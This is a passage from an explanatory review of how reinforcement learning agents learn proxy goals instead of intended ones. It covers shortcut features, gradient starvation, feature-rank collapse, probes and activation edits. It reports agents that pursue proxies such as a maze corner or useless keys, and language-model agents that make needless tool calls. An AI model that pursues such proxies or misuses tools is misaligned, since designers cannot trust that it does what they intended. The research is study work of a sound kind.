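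To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But one agent ranked the green line first, the red line second and the yellow gem last, so it may have learned something about shape.

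The reward was the same for the red and green grids, and the outcome depended on the random seed. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing a single trained agent is therefore weak evidence about what the same training would produce if repeated.

Brown and Young's finding that agents prefer shape isn't a general rule either. Their agent trained to reach a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, while the one trained to reach a red diamond favoured red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. They trained each agent with a single seed, so the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than any single case.

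Their experiments also show that an agent's current reward may not explain its goal. An agent that first learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for either. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent put less weight on what was new about the second goal. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which the features that dominate a network's learning hinder the learning of others.

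### Keys, chests and easier games

The corner and the colour yellow merely coincided with the goal, but a proxy can also be a means to it. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, and an agent could do well without tracking how many chests were left.

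The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reproduced the failure with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. As with the cheese, the failure persisted until about 10% of the training mazes resembled the test.

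These tests are small and purpose-built, whereas Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a wide range of algorithms on standard Atari games, each trained for 200 million frames. They altered the games by overwriting the console's memory, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars.

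People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version in 13 out of 15 games. The agents mostly did worse. IMPALA uses a larger network than the others and held up best of those that learn directly from pixels, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. In Pong, the cause was already known to be that agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

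The researchers chose these 15 alterations partly because most agents did worse on them, so we can't tell from the results how common such failures are. A lower score may also reflect either kind of failure. An agent faced with a road full of parked cars may be competently pursuing something other than reaching the far side, or it may just be unable to act competently there.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen, such as their positions and colours, instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, and one type, which uses decision trees to choose its actions, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay caused large drops. Giving an agent the relevant features evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use them well.

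### Recognition regret and decision regret

An agent can do badly because its encoder discarded something or because its actor misused what the encoder kept. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's regret between the two. Let V(φ, π) be the expected return of an agent with encoder φ and actor π, and let φ₀ and π₀ be the ones it actually has. Then

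recognition regret = max over φ and π of V(φ, π) − max over π of V(φ₀, π)

decision regret = max over π of V(φ₀, π) − V(φ₀, π₀)

Recognition regret is the loss that even the best possible actor would have with this encoder. Decision regret is the additional loss from using an actor that isn't the best one for the encoder. Total regret is the sum of the two.

In the corridor, two lamp-followers can behave identically but have different kinds of regret. Once the coin and the lamp are independent, the best agent always succeeds and a lamp-follower succeeds half the time, so its regret is 0.5, ignoring discounting. If its representation contains only the lamp's end, no actor using that representation could do better than 0.5, so all of the regret is recognition regret. If the representation also contains the coin's end, a better actor could succeed every time, so all of the regret is decision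 regret.

Hüyük and colleagues estimate the two parts by freezing a trained agent's encoder and retraining its actor in the new environment. The improvement is the decision regret. The remaining performance gap between this agent and one trained entirely in the new environment is the recognition regret. This method requires training in the new environment, so it diagnoses a failure after someone has found it.

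One of their examples is a small maze in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. The door can be at the north end, the centre or the south end of a wall. In training, the key and door are red when the door is in the north, green in the centre and blue in the south, so the agent can tell where to go from the colour alone. In the test, both are always grey. The researchers trained three kinds of agent, each with a different filter on its images. The table gives their average regret, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

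| Filter on the images | Regret in training | Regret in the test | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| False doors hide the real one, leaving only the colour as a cue | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Key and door always grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With false doors, the encoder learned to extract the colour, which is useless in the test. Hüyük and colleagues call this representation *under-specific* because it lacks something the task requires. With no filter, the representation mostly retained what the agent needed but mixed it with colour, which they call *over-specific*. A grey door in the north therefore looked different from a red door in the same place, and the actor had never learned how to respond to the grey one. The split isn't clean, though, because individual unfiltered agents differed widely. Their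 recognition part averaged 0.264, with a spread of 0.388.

Hüyük and colleagues tried to remove excess information from the unfiltered agents' representations by giving their encoders fewer than the original 64 output channels. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose and the total didn't improve. The smaller encoders had to leave something out, and because colour and door position were equally good guides in training, the reward didn't favour keeping door position.

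## Why does training on reward favour some features and lose others?

Reward did not favour door position over colour in that maze, yet each network learned a particular mixture of the two. When reward does not distinguish between features, what a network learns depends on how training adjusts its weights. Some features reduce the error quickly, and once the error is small, the network learns little about the others. A network can also lose features it already had if long training reduces the number of dimensions in its representation.

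### Two features and a shrinking error

A model with two weights can show the first process. Suppose a program must learn which way to go in the corridor, and a label y gives the correct direction, −1 for left and +1 for right. The program receives two numbers, x₁ = 2y from the lamp and x₂ = y from the coin. Each predicts the label perfectly, but the lamp's signal is twice as strong, perhaps because the lamp covers more of the screen.

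The program computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and goes right if the result is high. Its margin, meaning how strongly it leans towards the correct side, is m = 2w₁ + w₂, and it picks that side with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). This is logistic regression. Training lowers the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) by gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss:

rate of change of w₁ = 2(1 − p)

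rate of change of w₂ = 1(1 − p)

The updates to both weights are multiplied by the remaining error, 1 − p, so if both weights start at zero, w₁ is always twice w₂. The lamp's signal is also twice as strong as the coin's, so the lamp contributes 2w₁ to the margin while the coin contributes w₂, a ratio of 4 to 1.

The lamp also reduces the error that the coin's weight, w₂, learns from. By the time the program is 99% sure of the right direction, w₂ has reached only 0.92. Without the lamp, the same amount of training would have brought it to 2.92. If the lamp then burns out, the program trained on both features goes to the coin 71% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the coin alone. If the lamp and the coin are at opposite ends, it goes to the lamp 94% of the time. More training helps very little, because the coin's weight grows ever more slowly and its ratio to the lamp's weight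 never changes.

Learning from reward gives the same ratio. If the program receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct end, its expected reward is p, and following the gradient of p changes the weights at rates 2p(1 − p) and p(1 − p). Both rates again approach zero as p approaches 1.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for a version of this in which one feature is more frequent than the other. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define the term more generally, saying that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a two-class task with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, for a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. Their features are directions in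 the network's response to the training data, so they need not correspond to anything as recognisable as a coin.

They also demonstrate it in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers did not restore the curved boundary.

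*Spectral decoupling*, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights, did bring the lost feature back. It stops the network from becoming ever more confident based on one feature, so some error remains for the others to reduce. It would not recover the coin feature, though, because in the corridor model any loss that depends only on the program's output moves the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, with or without the penalty. Spectral decoupling can help only if the features differ in some training examples.

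### What makes a feature easy to learn

A shortcut can dominate even when it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the lamp is at the coin's end in a share α of the training episodes. At the start of training, the lamp's weight grows 2(2α − 1) times as fast as the coin's, because the episodes in which the lamp misleads reduce its weight. The lamp's weight therefore grows faster than the coin's if α is above 75%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the general condition, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the reliable feature. In its experiments on artificial data, the learned behaviour changed at about the point where this condition starts to hold.

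In this model, the coin eventually outweighs the lamp. Episodes in which the lamp is misleading still have a large error when the others have almost none, so they dominate the later updates. This may partly explain why moving the coin in 2% of levels made such a difference in CoinRun.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets with two noisy features, a core feature and a shortcut. In one dataset, the core feature indicated the right answer 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. They then compared how much each trained model relied on the shortcut with how much the best possible classifier would.

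Linear models were relatively unbiased. This is consistent with the corridor model, because when both features are noisy, a linear model has a single best setting of its weights, and a stronger signal only affects how fast training reaches it. Adding one hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity produced a bias towards the shortcut, and further layers increased it. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks preferred the less reliable feature. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network also relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when the colour of the smaller one was more reliable. The end wall's larger size may therefore have helped it outweigh the coin in CoinRun, although Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers, not agents.

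*Simplicity bias* is the general tendency of networks to fit data with simple functions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists gradient starvation and availability among the proposed explanations for it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers another. It treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimise the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed where the rule is wrong. A complicated rule gives a shorter total once there is enough data for the savings in corrections to exceed its extra length. In the paper's experiments, networks switched from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data grew, in the same order as an ideal compressor. A shortcut that is never wrong needs no corrections, so on this account no amount of data would make an agent switch from the lamp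 to a more complicated feature.

The strength of the bias depends partly on choices unrelated to the task, such as the optimizer. Adam, a widely used one, divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradient. In the corridor model it would move both weights equally, so the lamp would contribute twice as much as the coin instead of four times as much. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain gradient descent with Muon, which learns features more evenly, on images of digits with a misleading extra pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was dim and the digit dominated, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

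The activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, also affects which features a network learns. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for alternatives to ReLU, the standard choice, which outputs zero for negative inputs. They found better functions for several tasks where networks tend to learn shortcuts, but on ordinary image tasks the best function they found was almost identical to ReLU. Simplicity bias is evidently useful much of the time, which makes it hard to train away.

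### A tag that sets off a web search

These results come mostly from classifiers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in language models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. Their training set had 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 maths problems, which running Python code helps to solve. In each run, they attached an irrelevant tag to every question of one kind. The agent could choose its tool equally well from the tag or from the question itself.

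The agent was trained with a tag that looked like a web-index label on the factual questions. When the same tag was added to grade-school maths problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test that checks only answers would have missed the extra searches.

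Attaching code-like tags to the maths problems did not produce a comparable rise in needless Python calls. Yang and colleagues attribute this to what the agent learned, since its validation accuracy during training rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on the maths problems. That fits the corridor model, where the lamp gains weight only while the program improves at the task. The tag's meaning also mattered, because when the researchers put the code-like tags on the factual questions, which the agent did learn, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

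The remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the agent's reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. Needless searches on maths problems almost disappeared, and accuracy stayed about the same. The penalty works because relying on the tag now reduces the reward, but the designer has to know in advance that the agent might choose tools badly.

### Predicting which features an agent will pursue

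If some features are systematically easier to learn, it should be possible to predict an agent's goal from its training. Brown and Young tried this with agents trained by PPO in 8 × 8 mazes. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, then retrained copies of each on eight other goals, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

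They tested every agent in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. In each environment they ran 100 episodes and counted which object the agent reached first. The scores work like chess ratings, where the difference between two scores gives the odds. They predicted 89.73% of the held-out choices, excluding near-ties. This figure also covers 190 further agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

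On average, as in the single agents described earlier, some features counted for more than others, early goals persisted, and a feature shared by both goals held back the new one. The shared feature itself gained more weight.

Brown and Young then built a model, *latent policy gradients*, that reproduces these patterns without training a network. It represents an agent by ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object with features φ has the value v = φ·Sw, where S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects another. The probability that the agent reaches the object rather than nothing is e^v/(1 + e^v). The model simulates each stage of training by adjusting w in small steps that raise this probability for the stage's goal, and the second stage starts from the first stage's final w. A term that rewards some randomness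 stops the process when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is a fitted constant. The model uses 57 fitted numbers in total for all 298 agents.

The figures below apply the published values of S and τ to an agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses. They are calculated with each stage running until it settles, and without the model's small negative starting value.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of diamond shape |
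|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In every row, the values of the last goal's features add up to 1.43, which is 1/τ. An agent trained only on red crosses gets two thirds of that from the shape, because the cross shape gains value faster than red does. With red diamonds, red gains value faster than the shape. When red crosses follow red diamonds, red already supplies more than half of the required value, so the cross shape ends up with 0.36 instead of 0.97. The diamond shape keeps nearly all its value because nothing in the second stage penalises it. The real agents trained on these goals behaved in much the same way. Psychologists who study animal learning call this effect *blocking*. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later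 accompanies the tone.

Brown and Young measure the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with a loss on which 0 is perfect. Their model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and 0.125 for the best possible model that adds up the values of separate features. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, again excluding near-ties. Counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects lowers this to 79.03%. When the researchers fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages far better than chance.

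A version that considered only the last stage did much worse, with a loss of 0.204. One that included both stages but ignored their order reached 0.153, so which goal came first seems to matter less than the examples of blocking suggest. The fitted numbers also come from one type of network in one kind of maze, so another designer would have to train many agents before they could predict the next one.

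### How a representation loses dimensions

An agent can also lose features that it once had. To measure this, researchers feed many states through the network and put the resulting vectors into a matrix with one row per state. A calculation called singular value decomposition finds the independent directions along which these vectors extend, and gives each a singular value that measures how far. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, define the *feature rank* as the number of singular values above a small threshold ε, after dividing the matrix by the square root of the number of states:

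feature rank = number of singular values of Φ/√n greater than ε

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative measure, the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up 99% of the total. If every feature shrinks towards zero at the same rate, Lyle and colleagues' count falls to zero, but Kumar and colleagues' count stays the same.

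The rank matters because the last layer of a value network usually takes a weighted sum of the features. If the feature vectors for two states are almost the same, the last layer can't give those states very different values. Training has to change the earlier layers first, which is slower.

Kumar and colleagues found that the rank fell steeply in agents that learn from their own value estimates. DQN, for example, trains its estimate for a state towards the next reward plus its own estimate for the following state, which is called *bootstrapping*. In Atari agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained active. In agents that collected their own data, the rank fell sooner when they made more updates per step of experience.

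Several controls suggest that bootstrapping causes the fall in rank. The rank still fell when the researchers restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, and when the policy stayed fixed. It did not fall when they trained the network on returns the agent actually collected.

Their theory explains why repetition could do this. A fit that stops early reproduces strong patterns in its targets well and weak patterns poorly, and bootstrapping makes the output of each fit part of the next target. Suppose that 90% of one pattern survives each round and 50% of another. If the rewards add one unit of each pattern every round, the first builds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 and the second to only 2. This example is simplified, and the general proof also treats the network as a much simpler mathematical object. Training on collected returns avoids the build-up because its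 targets do not depend on earlier fits. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), by Gulcehre and colleagues, found that bootstrapping alone could not account for the collapse in the agents they studied.

### When there is no reward to learn from

Lyle and colleagues identify another cause. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must make a long sequence of moves before scoring, an agent may go millions of steps without reward. The target for its value estimates is then zero everywhere. The network can reach this target by setting the last layer's weights to zero, but it can also do so by shrinking the features.

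The pressure on the features to shrink grows with the number of outputs that share them. A single output is a weighted sum of the features, so it can be zero while the features remain large, as long as the weighted terms cancel. Many outputs that weight the features differently can all be zero only if every feature is zero. Lyle and colleagues show that the features do shrink to zero in an idealised model with infinitely many fixed outputs and no reward. For a state that always leads back to itself, each feature decays as e^(−(1−γ)t), where γ is the discount factor.

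Even with reward added, this model loses some features. In one version, each state's vector ends up as the state's value multiplied by a single random vector, so states with the same value become indistinguishable even if they differ in other ways. Real networks have finitely many outputs and also adjust the last layer, so they need not lose as much. But if training pushes a ReLU unit below zero for every input, the unit outputs zero and no longer receives a gradient, so it may never recover.

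The experiments match the theory's main prediction. Feature rank was lower in Montezuma's Revenge than in Pong, where points come often, and some of the largest collapses were in QR-DQN, an agent with many outputs per action. Lyle and colleagues also tested *capacity loss*, a decline in the network's ability to fit new targets. They took copies of Atari agents saved at different points in training and trained each for 50,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of a random network. Later copies did modestly worse in most games. In simpler tests with images of digits, sufficiently large networks did not lose capacity and even got better at fitting new targets.

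### Anchoring the network to its starting point

Lyle and colleagues' remedy, Initial Feature Regularization or InFeR, adds k extra outputs g_i to the representation. Each is a random weighted sum of the features at the start of training. A saved copy of the initial network supplies the targets, and the agent pays a penalty when its outputs drift away from them:

penalty = average over stored observations of Σ_i (g_i(x; θ) − β·g_i(x; θ₀))²

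θ denotes the current weights, θ₀ the initial weights, and β a factor that scales up the targets. The main experiments used 10 outputs and β = 100. A network whose features have all shrunk to zero cannot produce these targets, so the penalty discourages collapse.

Adding InFeR to Rainbow, a strong variant of DQN, improved its overall performance across 57 Atari games, mostly through gains in games where Rainbow was well below human level. In Montezuma's Revenge, Double DQN, a simpler agent that explores by occasionally acting at random, had scored nothing throughout training. With InFeR, Double DQN overtook standard Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, so poor exploration was not the only reason it had failed.

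InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids and Jamesbond. Doubling the width of the layer that holds the representation reduced this slowdown and in some games reversed it, so InFeR's penalty probably used capacity that the smaller network needed. Giving Rainbow's last layer the features of a separate random network did not improve its scores, so the availability of random features does not by itself explain InFeR's benefit. The researchers conclude that InFeR changes how the whole network learns.

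InFeR preserves ten random readouts of the untrained network's features, whether or not they capture what matters to the designer. The coin's position may barely affect these readouts. Auxiliary tasks, which add further prediction targets, give the designer more control over what the network keeps.

### Does a low rank cause poor performance?

Kumar and colleagues found that performance generally declined as the rank fell. In the games where Rainbow does not reach superhuman scores, Lyle and colleagues found that agents with a low rank stayed below half the human score. In a version of Pong with fewer reward signals, one agent's representation collapsed, and the agent learned to play only after the rank recovered. Lyle and colleagues concluded that a high enough rank seems to be necessary for progress but does not guarantee it.

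In later tests, Gulcehre and colleagues found a direct association between rank and performance only under restricted conditions, and it disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the learning rate and the activation function can affect both rank and performance. They interpret those results as showing that a collapse to a very low rank still reliably identifies agents that have failed to fit their data. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites counterexamples in which rank was misleading about whether a network could still learn.

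Recent studies of single systems tend to find that rank and performance are correlated. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), an agent that learned several Atari games at once performed worse as its rank declined. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two agents on a miniature version of Breakout. One had a nearly maximal rank from early on and learned faster, while the other took about 40 million steps to reach a similar rank. The researchers say they cannot establish whether the higher rank caused the faster learning or the reverse.

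*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent test, separates two faults, a shrinking representation and runaway value estimates. It covers 612 training runs on simulated robots, with large critics and up to 16 updates per step of experience. A run was stopped if the critic's error or its value estimates exploded. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the critics lost much of their rank and more than three quarters of their units were nearly inactive, but the robots kept improving and no run was stopped.

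On Walker2d, a walking robot, 31 of 64 runs with identical settings failed. Bu and colleagues compared how well early measurements predicted which runs would fail, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Growth in the value estimates scored 0.78, while the share of inactive units scored 0.38 and was not a useful predictor. The fall in rank after learning had begun scored 0.79, so it was also a warning sign, though it happened at about the same time as the value estimates took off. Collapse was harmful on HalfCheetah too. Resetting the critic at intervals led to higher returns in all six paired runs, so the collapsed critics had been good enough to learn with but not as good as fresh ones.

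None of these measurements identifies which features disappeared. In the corridor, a representation that contains the agent's position and the lamp's end can have the same rank as one that contains the agent's position and the coin's end. A network can also have a high rank because it records the texture of the walls in detail. To find out whether a network still represents the coin's end, one has to test for that feature directly.

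## Is the feature missing from the network, or present and unused?

An agent that walks to the lamp may have no record of the coin, or it may have one and never act on it. Its behaviour is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the network. They freeze the network, run it through many situations, and record its *activations*, the numbers its units output. They then train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict a feature from these activations, such as which end the coin is at. The coin and the lamp must be apart in some of these situations, or a probe that reads only the lamp's position will score 100%.

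If recovering the feature takes a large, complicated probe, the result shows only that the network has not destroyed the feature. If a simple probe can recover it, a later layer could easily use it. To show that the agent does use it, researchers have to change the feature inside the network and see whether the agent acts differently.

### How much an untrained network passes on

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) measured how much a probe can read from an untrained network in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. An Atari console stores facts such as the ball's position in memory, so the correct answers are available. They trained linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, on encoders that output 256 numbers. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed and false detections.

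| | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Pong | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Small objects in all games | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

A network with random weights scrambles an image, but different images still mostly produce different outputs, and a probe can use those differences to detect features. Probes do worst on small objects, probably because these change only a few pixels.

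An untrained encoder seems to preserve the ball and the paddles in Pong, despite the low score. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes five Pong agents whose encoders kept their random starting weights throughout training. All five finished with scores between +16 and +20, out of a maximum of +21. They took at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent with a trained encoder. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every image, agents with untrained encoders learned about as fast as agents with trained encoders did on the original images.

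The positions must therefore have survived the random encoder in some form. Norton's encoder outputs 3,136 numbers instead of 256, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they illustrate why a failed probe is weak evidence that a feature is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that failure shows only that a linear probe cannot read the feature at that point in the network.

### What a probe's score needs to beat

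A more powerful probe misses fewer features, but it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that identified each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. They also set a control task, in which every word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model cannot have encoded these labels, so a probe can only memorise them.

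A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer barely improved the score on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

Even a well-chosen probe can find a feature that did not help the network in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. For one type of network, a probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had varied in tense. Much of this information came from word representations learned in an earlier training task. When the networks started from random word representations, the scores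 fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

They also built an artificial task, closer to the coin and the lamp, in which the network had to compare the first letters of two strings. In one version, an extra letter, c, appeared in both strings whenever the correct answer was yes. In another, c appeared at random. Probes detected c well above chance in both versions. Smaller networks did the main task equally well but retained less information about c, so spare capacity may help an unneeded feature survive.

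These results suggest several comparisons for a probe of the coin:

- The same probe on the raw observation shows how much it can work out without the network.
- The same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much gets through without any learning.
- The same probe with random labels shows how much it can memorise.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, makes the same point about random networks. A score that beats all three baselines still does not show that the agent uses the coin.

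### Changing the feature and watching what happens

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed features from BERT, another language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

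| Feature | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing the feature | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could easily read where phrases start, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six features tested, higher probe accuracy did not mean that BERT's predictions depended more on a feature. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so a feature that is unused in one layer may have mattered in an earlier one.

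Removing a feature can also fail to show that the network uses it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes removing information that was essential to a reasoning task. Probes could no longer detect the information, but performance did not drop, possibly because the network stores it in more than one form.

Researchers edited the weights of a CoinRun agent to blind it to buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and it handled other dangers as well as before. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited agent must still have been detecting many buzzsaws in some other way.

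Researchers can also add a feature by editing a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combined probes with such edits in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, or whether and where the agent would push a box off it. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw observation, so the network had computed information that was hard to read from the board.

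The researchers then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take a long route where it would normally take a short one. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar size. Edits to the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that these levels were simple and that harder ones required a more precise edit.

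*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods of editing activations often push them outside the range the network normally produces. An agent's response to such an edit may therefore reveal little about how the agent works without it.

### The cheese channels

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) applied such tests to one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the mouse had to choose between it and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the two paths divided, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.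 The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers inspected the channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked the mouse's most likely action at the square where the paths divided. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though they seem to carry other information as well.

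Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored it, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

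This mouse had not lost the cheese. Its network recorded the position and used it, but the pull of the corner sometimes won.

That doesn't show that networks keep features they don't need. In training, the cheese had appeared anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, so the mouse needed the cheese's position to collect the reward quickly. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner would be a better test. Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of mice trained with different regions, but they looked for channels mainly in the mouse trained with the 5 × 5 region.

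### One set of channels for several goals

The cheese was easy to find because it had its own channels. A more recent analysis found that objects shared channels in an agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. The researchers placed each key and the gem in turn at the same spot in a maze and made the agent repeat the same moves. The same channels responded to all four, in nearly the same pattern over time but at different strengths.

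Since strength seemed to matter, the researchers tried adding the same constant to every activation in a layer. In a maze without locks, the agent normally went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 made it go to the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first in 52%.

Strongly negative activations probably mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects each object. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent always went to the remaining arm. Zero is within the normal range, so this result is better evidence than those from many of their other edits, which used values the network almost never produces. Most of the results come from a single saved version of one small network.

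Probe accuracy varied greatly between layers. A probe on the third convolutional layer identified the agent's next target with 99.3% accuracy, but a probe on the last layer did no better than guessing. Probing the whole first layer also failed, although several single channels in that layer could identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy. Someone who had probed only the first or last layer could have concluded that the network did not represent its targets.

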